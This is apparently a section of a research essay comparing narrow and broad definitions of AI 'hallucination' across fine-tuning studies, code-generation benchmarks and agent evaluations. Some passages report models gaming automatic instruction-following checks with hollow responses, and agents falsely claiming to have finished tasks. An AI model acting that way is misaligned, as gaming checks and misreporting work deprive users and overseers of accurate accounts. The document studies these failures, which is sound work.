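However, the detector cannot show that the errors share a cause, because it learned only what they look like. The researchers made the training examples by having GPT-4o insert each type of error into a correct answer, and they made the test examples the same way. GPT-4o inserted a wrong date or skipped a requirement because it was told to, but an ordinary model might make those mistakes for unrelated reasons.

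### Training for one and measuring the other

Training experiments provide more direct evidence, because researchers can improve one behaviour and measure the effect on the other. Teaching a model to follow instructions can damage its factual knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples of instructions and answers. Its accuracy on a separate set of factual questions fell by 7.4 percentage points from its peak.

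Two changes to the training method each prevented most of that loss. Self-distillation, which limits how far the model's outputs drift during training, cut the loss to 1.7 points and slightly improved the quality of the model's responses to instructions compared with ordinary training. Updating only the model's attention layers cut the loss to 0.9 points but modestly reduced response quality.

Training on people's preferences can cause a similar problem. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) examines a standard method that trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. The method raised one small Llama model's hallucination rate from 11% to 15%. A version that also accounted for factual accuracy reduced hallucinations in all seven models and preserved or improved helpfulness in six. Helpfulness fell slightly in the seventh, Qwen3-8B,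 which had the largest reduction in hallucinations.

The opposite approach is to train for truth and check whether the model still follows instructions. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*) gave models a reward of one if nothing in an answer contradicted documents from the web, and zero otherwise. With this reward alone, a model would be safest saying nothing, so they also penalised it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

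With this method, Qwen3-8B's rate of false claims in long answers fell 39% from its starting level, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to general instructions, fell by only 1.4%. Another reward, based on the share of claims that were correct, reduced hallucinations less and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 22.8%. Chen and colleagues report no loss of instruction following with their method, but they stopped training if performance on any general test fell by more than 10%. Their result shows that developers can avoid a serious trade-off if they watch for one, but a trade-off could still occur.

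The same study shows how using one name for both failures can confuse claims about a remedy. On short questions, the model's rate of false answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, while its accuracy mostly held and it abstained more, so most of the missing false answers had become "I don't know". The remedy removed more than half of the hallucinations under the narrow definition but very few under a literal broad definition, because the user still did not get an answer.

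Rewards for meeting constraints have a different weakness. *VerIF* (2025) trained models with automatic checks on whether they followed instructions, and reported large improvements without harm to general abilities. But *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that a response can pass every such check while containing little real content. For example, an essay could have the right number of paragraphs but hardly discuss its subject. Publicly released models trained with this kind of reward met more constraints but gave worse responses.

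Yoon and colleagues propose adding a bonus for responses that the original model assigns high probability to when given the basic request without the extra constraints. Models trained with the combined reward beat their starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on tests with more detailed marking criteria. Constraint checking can therefore help remedy unmet requests, but the checks have to cover the substance of the request as well as its form.

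Training for correct reasoning may also weaken instruction following. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) tested reasoning models on mathematics problems with extra instructions. Responses that were both correct and compliant were less common than those that were only correct or those that were only compliant. That pattern alone does not prove a trade-off. If a model gets 40% of answers right and independently follows 40% of instructions, it will do both 16% of the time, only answer correctly 24% of the time, and only follow the instructions 24% of the time.

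Comparisons before and after training are more convincing. According to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), several Qwen models consistently became more accurate but less compliant with instructions after being trained to reason better. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) tracked "instruction hallucination" and "factuality hallucination" separately during training. Instruction hallucination rose sharply when a base model received reward-based training without first learning from worked examples.

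*The Policy Cliff* attributes the loss of compliance to an incomplete reward. If training rewards only correct answers, a model has no incentive to preserve its ability to follow instructions. The paper proposes a second reward for following them, which requires developers to score correctness and instruction-following separately, even if they call both kinds of failure hallucination.

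## Hallucination in code and agents

Unlike an essay, a computer program consists mostly of instructions to a machine rather than claims that a reader can check. A line of code that sorts a list is neither true nor false, and neither are most of an agent's actions, such as clicking a button on a web page. Researchers who study code or agents usually ask whether the output does what the user wanted, and many of them call it a hallucination when it doesn't.

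### Code that fails the request

Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CodeHalu*, argue that code has value only if it runs and passes its tests, so definitions designed for ordinary text do not carry over to it. They count code as a hallucination if it looks plausible but doesn't run as expected or doesn't meet the stated requirements. They had 17 models solve programming problems, ran each solution on test cases, and sorted the failures into four types:

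- Mapping: the code mishandles data, for example by asking for the tenth item in a list of nine.
- Naming: the code uses a variable, attribute or module that does not exist.
- Resource: the code runs out of memory or exceeds some other limit.
- Logic: the code runs but gives the wrong result, or the output collapses into repetition.

The table gives rates for five of the models on two of these types and on all four together.

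| Model | Naming | Logic | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20% | 58% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 68% | 39% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7% | 68% | 41% |
| Llama 2 7B | 76% | 55% | 49% |

GPT-4 had the lowest overall hallucination rate of the 17 models but ranked fifth on naming, where Claude 3 Haiku, fifth overall, had the lowest rate. The overall ranking depends partly on the mix of samples, 41% of which test for logic failures. The rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use because Tian and colleagues selected problems on which models often failed.

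The subtype closest to the usual meaning of "hallucination" covers code that tries to load a module that doesn't exist or can't be found. Ten of the 17 models tested never produced such code, including GPT-3.5, which failed 99.9% of the samples that tested for wrong results. Someone who read only GPT-3.5's overall rate might wrongly think it constantly invents libraries.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, studied code that has to fit into an existing project. They had six models attempt each of 230 Python tasks from real projects ten times, which produced 13,800 programs. They developed a set of categories by checking the programs for a tenth of the tasks against correct solutions, and three experienced programmers then labelled the rest.

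| Conflict with | Share of hallucinations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements | 43.5% | Ignoring the time zone that the task specified |
| Factual knowledge | 31.9% | Giving a real function a "year" setting that it does not have |
| Project context | 24.6% | Calling a function whose name is close to that of a real one in the project |

These categories follow *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, which separates conflicts with the input, with facts and with context. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) had already adapted this division for code. Zhang and colleagues remark that a conflict with the project is in a sense also a factual conflict, since it violates facts about that project. If project conflicts count as factual, the narrow definition would cover at most 56% of what they call hallucination.

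The largest category also includes requirements that users seldom state. About 7% of all the hallucinations involved security, speed, style or maintainability. For instance, one program read a settings file with a function that can let an attacker run commands, although a safer version was available. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a study of automotive software, similarly includes security weaknesses and badly structured or overly complex code. A program that does everything the user asked could then be a hallucination because it is untidy. This usage is wider than even the broad definition, unless we assume that every request for code includes a request for tidy code.

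The models Zhang and colleagues tested were weak by current standards. The best, GPT-3.5, passed the tests about 10% of the time, so the shares come from models that failed most of the time.

### Ordinary bugs

Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts customer orders with the newest first. One model calls "sort_by_recency", a library function that does not exist. Another writes a function that runs but puts the oldest orders first. Tian and colleagues would call both programs hallucinations, as would Zhang and colleagues, but the second program contains a mistake that human programmers often make.

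Nothing in the second program distinguishes it from an ordinary bug. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that most categories of bug in AI-generated code also occur in code that people write, and that hallucination overlaps with several of them. Tian and colleagues suggest that researchers who study errors ask which rule the code broke, while those who study hallucinations ask why the model broke it. But they classify code by running it, and a failed test doesn't show why the order is reversed. The same code could result from a neglected instruction, if the model ignored the words "newest first", or from a factual mistake, if it was wrong about which way the library's sorting function works.

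In *CodeTD*, Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by ignoring causes. They count any code that doesn't solve the task in the prompt as a hallucination, and they estimate that about 78% of incorrect code from modern models has a logical error, as the sorting function does. Their definition is easy to apply wherever good tests exist. But a hallucination rate that counts every unmet request gives developers no information beyond the pass rate they already had.

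Their detector is useful whatever one calls the failures. It tries to predict whether code will fail without running it, by measuring how strongly the model's attention connects the code to the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.86 for one model on a set of short problems and 0.69 on a more realistic set.

Other researchers don't count ordinary bugs as hallucinations. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) treats existing libraries and any context from the user as the facts of the world. Code that uses an invented function contradicts those facts, whereas a syntax error is more like a grammatical mistake.

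In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) propose a practical test, asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on. A sorting program with one wrong boundary passes this test because the method is real and only a detail needs correcting. A program that imports a nonexistent module fails it because debugging cannot make the module exist. By this test, the function that puts the oldest orders first has an ordinary error.

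The schemes disagree about most cases other than an invented package:

| Code | Zhang and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Dasu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports an invented package | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Sorts in the wrong order | Hallucination | Hallucination | Ordinary error |
| Sorts correctly, but by a different method from the one requested | Hallucination | Hallucination by the definition, but the tests may miss it | Hallucination, if the code quietly substitutes the method |
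| Reads a file in an unsafe way | Hallucination | Not counted if it passes the tests | Ordinary error |

*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives a third case, in which a model writes a bubble sort when the user wanted a merge sort. Both methods sort a list correctly, but bubble sort is much slower on long lists. Tests that check only the final order would pass the bubble sort, so an evaluator who relies on them can miss the unmet request, even if they define hallucination as any output that fails the request.

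The debugger test also has difficult cases. A function named "newest_first" that puts the oldest orders first has a false name. Dasu and colleagues count false names and comments as one way a hallucination can appear, but a debugger could make this name true by reversing the order. Their boundary therefore depends both on whether the claim is false now and on whether a repair could make it true.

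They also count some unmet requests as hallucinations. One of their tasks asks for the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, but only among runs of even length. They say a model that gives the textbook solution and ignores the length has "substituted" the task, though a debugger could add the missing condition. They even include responses that make no claim because the model used up its output limit on reasoning before giving an answer, though these were only 33 of 6,137 responses.

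### Requests for things that do not exist

To separate invention from ordinary error, Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests, most of which no program could satisfy. Some name a nonexistent package, and others ask for something mathematically impossible. They added 91 similar requests that a program could satisfy, to catch models that reject everything. Another model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 130 of 138 examples.

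The 17 models hallucinated on 54% of the 270 requests and correctly objected to 31%. Dasu and colleagues call these objections refusals, although they are unrelated to safety policy. Two-thirds of the hallucinations came with no warning. The largest model gave installation instructions, settings and a security tip for "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that does not exist. An attacker can register an invented name like this for a malicious package, and a developer who follows the instructions may install it.

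This danger is a good reason to count invented packages separately from reversed lists. Another good reason to count separately, this time from impossible tasks, is that model size affected the two differently. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer hallucinated on 84% of impossible tasks, and those with at least 80 billion on 32%. For nonexistent packages and features, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. All the models had publicly available weights, so these rates may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

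Running the code would miss many of these hallucinations, because in 43% of them the code could compile and run, and only the comments or explanation made a false claim. Looking only for false claims would miss the reversed list if the function had a neutral name and no comments.

### The missing button

Agents make the difference between false beliefs and unmet requests easier to see. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form that has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a button with the identifier "submit-btn" and writes that it will now click Submit to complete the payment.

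The reference world here is the page's underlying code, which the agent can see. The user's instruction cannot override that code, so the claim that a Submit button exists is false and the output is a hallucination.

The user was the first to assume that the button existed. An agent that clicked "Confirm Payment" instead would depart from the wording of the instruction but would probably do what the user wanted. Asking first might be better still, since money is involved. The broad definition would count both of these sensible responses as hallucinations if the instruction were read literally.

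Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" only for false beliefs like this one and classify errors in planning and instruction following separately. The first row below is their example, and the other two are variations on it.

| What the agent does | Liu and colleagues' category | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to click a Submit button that isn't there | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Reads the page correctly but confirms the payment before entering the card number | Planning error | Hallucination |
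| Reads the page correctly but goes off to look at other products | Instruction-following error | Hallucination |

According to Liu and colleagues, MIRAGE-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for agents, treats hallucinations as actions that are unfaithful or inappropriate given the task instructions, the task history or what the agent observes. Clicking the missing button conflicts with what the agent observes, and paying the same bill twice conflicts with the history. Looking at other products conflicts with the instructions, so it would count as a hallucination on MIRAGE-Bench but not under Liu and colleagues' division. They say that benchmarks for agents fit their general framework, but the framework cannot count this last kind of failure as hallucination unless they drop their distinction between hallucinating and ignoring a goal.

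Counting every unfaithful action, as MIRAGE-Bench does, has a practical advantage because an observer often can't tell what an agent believes. If an agent clicks "Cancel" without comment, it may have mistaken the button for another one, expected it to reset the form, or lost track of the goal. These explanations correspond to Liu and colleagues' three categories. An evaluator using MIRAGE-Bench's approach doesn't have to choose between them, though a developer trying to fix the agent still needs to know which one is right.

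### Actions as implied claims

A supporter of the narrow definition can account for silent actions by treating them as implied claims. Clicking a button implies that the button exists, just as importing a package implies that the package exists. Liu and colleagues take this view when they say that an output can be a hallucination because of the world its text or actions imply.

This works well if an action implies only what must be true for the action to be possible. Calling the invented function then implies a false claim, that the function exists, but returning the reversed list doesn't. As with text, the implied claims cannot include "this is what you asked for", because then every output that fails the request would imply a false claim and the two definitions would be the same.

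But the rule sometimes counts actions that aren't hallucinations. A programmer who isn't sure whether a file exists may try to open it to find out. An agent that does the same and fails hasn't claimed that the file exists. To exclude such cases, an evaluator has to decide whether the agent was checking for the file or assuming it was there, which again requires judging the agent's beliefs.

The rule also excludes some of the worst mistakes. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete last year's backup and it deletes this year's. The file existed and the deletion worked, so the action itself implied nothing false. It would imply "this is last year's backup" only if the agent had confused the two files, which the deletion alone does not show. Trying to delete a file that does not exist would imply a false claim, but it would only cause an error message.

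Failing to act is even harder to treat as a claim. If an agent should send three invitations but stops after two, nothing it has done implies that it sent the third. I think the narrow definition still works for code and agents, but only if we use other measures for many of their most serious failures.

### Two systems that use the word broadly

The broad usage has spread to systems that have little to do with chat. *Intent Engine* (Islam and Calheiros, 2026) describes a program that turns a request about where to run a piece of software into a precise specification that other software can read. For example, a user might ask for a machine in the cloud with the lowest memory use.

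Islam and Calheiros record three kinds of hallucination, each scored as 0 or 1 for every response, and add up the averages. They tested the system on 716 requests, of which 195 were deliberately ambiguous, contradictory, malformed or unsupported. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The middle columns give the share of responses with each kind of hallucination:

| Method | Unsupported constraint | Wrong or missing value | Broken format | Total |
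|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.6006 |
| Prompt with examples and step-by-step reasoning | 13% | 26% | 0.6% | 0.4008 |
| Intent Engine | 0.8% | 8% | 0.4% | 0.0894 |

The total is the average number of kinds of hallucination per response, not the share of responses with a hallucination. A response can have more than one kind, so a total of 0.6006 means between 30% and 60% of responses had at least one. Islam and Calheiros report that their system reduced hallucination by 85% compared with the plain prompt. The reduction was 78% compared with the best prompt they tried. Adding examples and reasoning to the prompt made wrong values more common, which the total doesn't show.

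A narrow definition of hallucination could cover extra constraints and wrong values. An extra constraint falsely implies that the user asked for it, and a wrong value misstates either the request or the condition of the machines. A specification with a broken format may contain no false statements, but the software that needs it may be unable to use it.

Even this broad usage doesn't cover every unmet request. Correctly rejecting an impossible request does not count as a hallucination. Dropping a constraint doesn't seem to count either, because the second kind covers only the values of constraints that otherwise match the correct ones. If the user asked for a machine in the cloud and the specification left out "in the cloud", the omission would lower a separate accuracy score but might not affect the hallucination score.

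Islam and Calheiros also simulated other software using the specifications. Specifications from the best prompt led to a failure in 31% of cases, and those from Intent Engine in 2%. Nearly all the failures with the prompt occurred because no machine matched the specification, and the software ended up on an unsuitable machine in only about 1.5% of cases. Most of the errors would therefore have visibly stopped the process.

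*DuIVRS-2* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone system that calls businesses to check their details for Baidu Maps. At each turn, the system chooses its next question from a short list. The researchers count a question as a hallucination if it contradicts the conversation or isn't on the list. In one example, a simplified version they built for comparison was supposed to confirm a shop's name and opening hours. After the owner confirmed the name, it asked whether the shop offered parking.

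A question about parking asserts nothing, so it is hard to call it a false claim. It did fail a request, but the request was Baidu's, and the shop owner who heard the question had not asked for anything. Another version gave an invalid answer, "D", when the only options were A, B and C.

The researchers report a hallucination rate of 0% for the finished system. For systems that choose from the list, however, they checked only whether the choice was on it. That measure is narrower than the definition sounds, and narrower than either side of the dispute would want. In separate tests, human annotators judged an average of 77% of the finished system's responses correct, so it could choose a listed question that was wrong for the conversation without being counted as hallucinating. A version that did not reason before choosing got only 39% right, but its hallucination rate was 2.08%.

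### False reports of completed work

The two definitions agree when an agent fails to do something but says it did. Liu and colleagues count an agent as hallucinating if it claims to have clicked a button that does not exist. The broad definition also counts this output because the agent did not do what the user requested. Dasu and colleagues describe the equivalent in code, where a model writes a program that ignores a stated constraint and claims in its explanation that the program satisfies it.

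Suppose the agent with three invitations to send finds that one address is invalid.

| Work | Report | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends two | "I sent two, but the third address is invalid." | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Sends two | None | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Sends two | "I sent all three." | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The work is equally incomplete in the honest report and the false one, but a user who knows about the invalid address can correct it, while one who believes that all three invitations went out has no reason to check. Under the broad definition, both reports are hallucinations. Under the narrow definition, only the false one is, but that definition also doesn't distinguish an agent that stopped silently from one that explained the problem.

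An evaluator could instead check the work and the report separately, by looking at which messages went out and then comparing the report with that record. This is easier than most fact-checking because the software usually keeps a log of what the agent did. It works less well for a report such as "I read the whole document carefully", because a log can show that the agent opened the document but not how carefully the agent read it.
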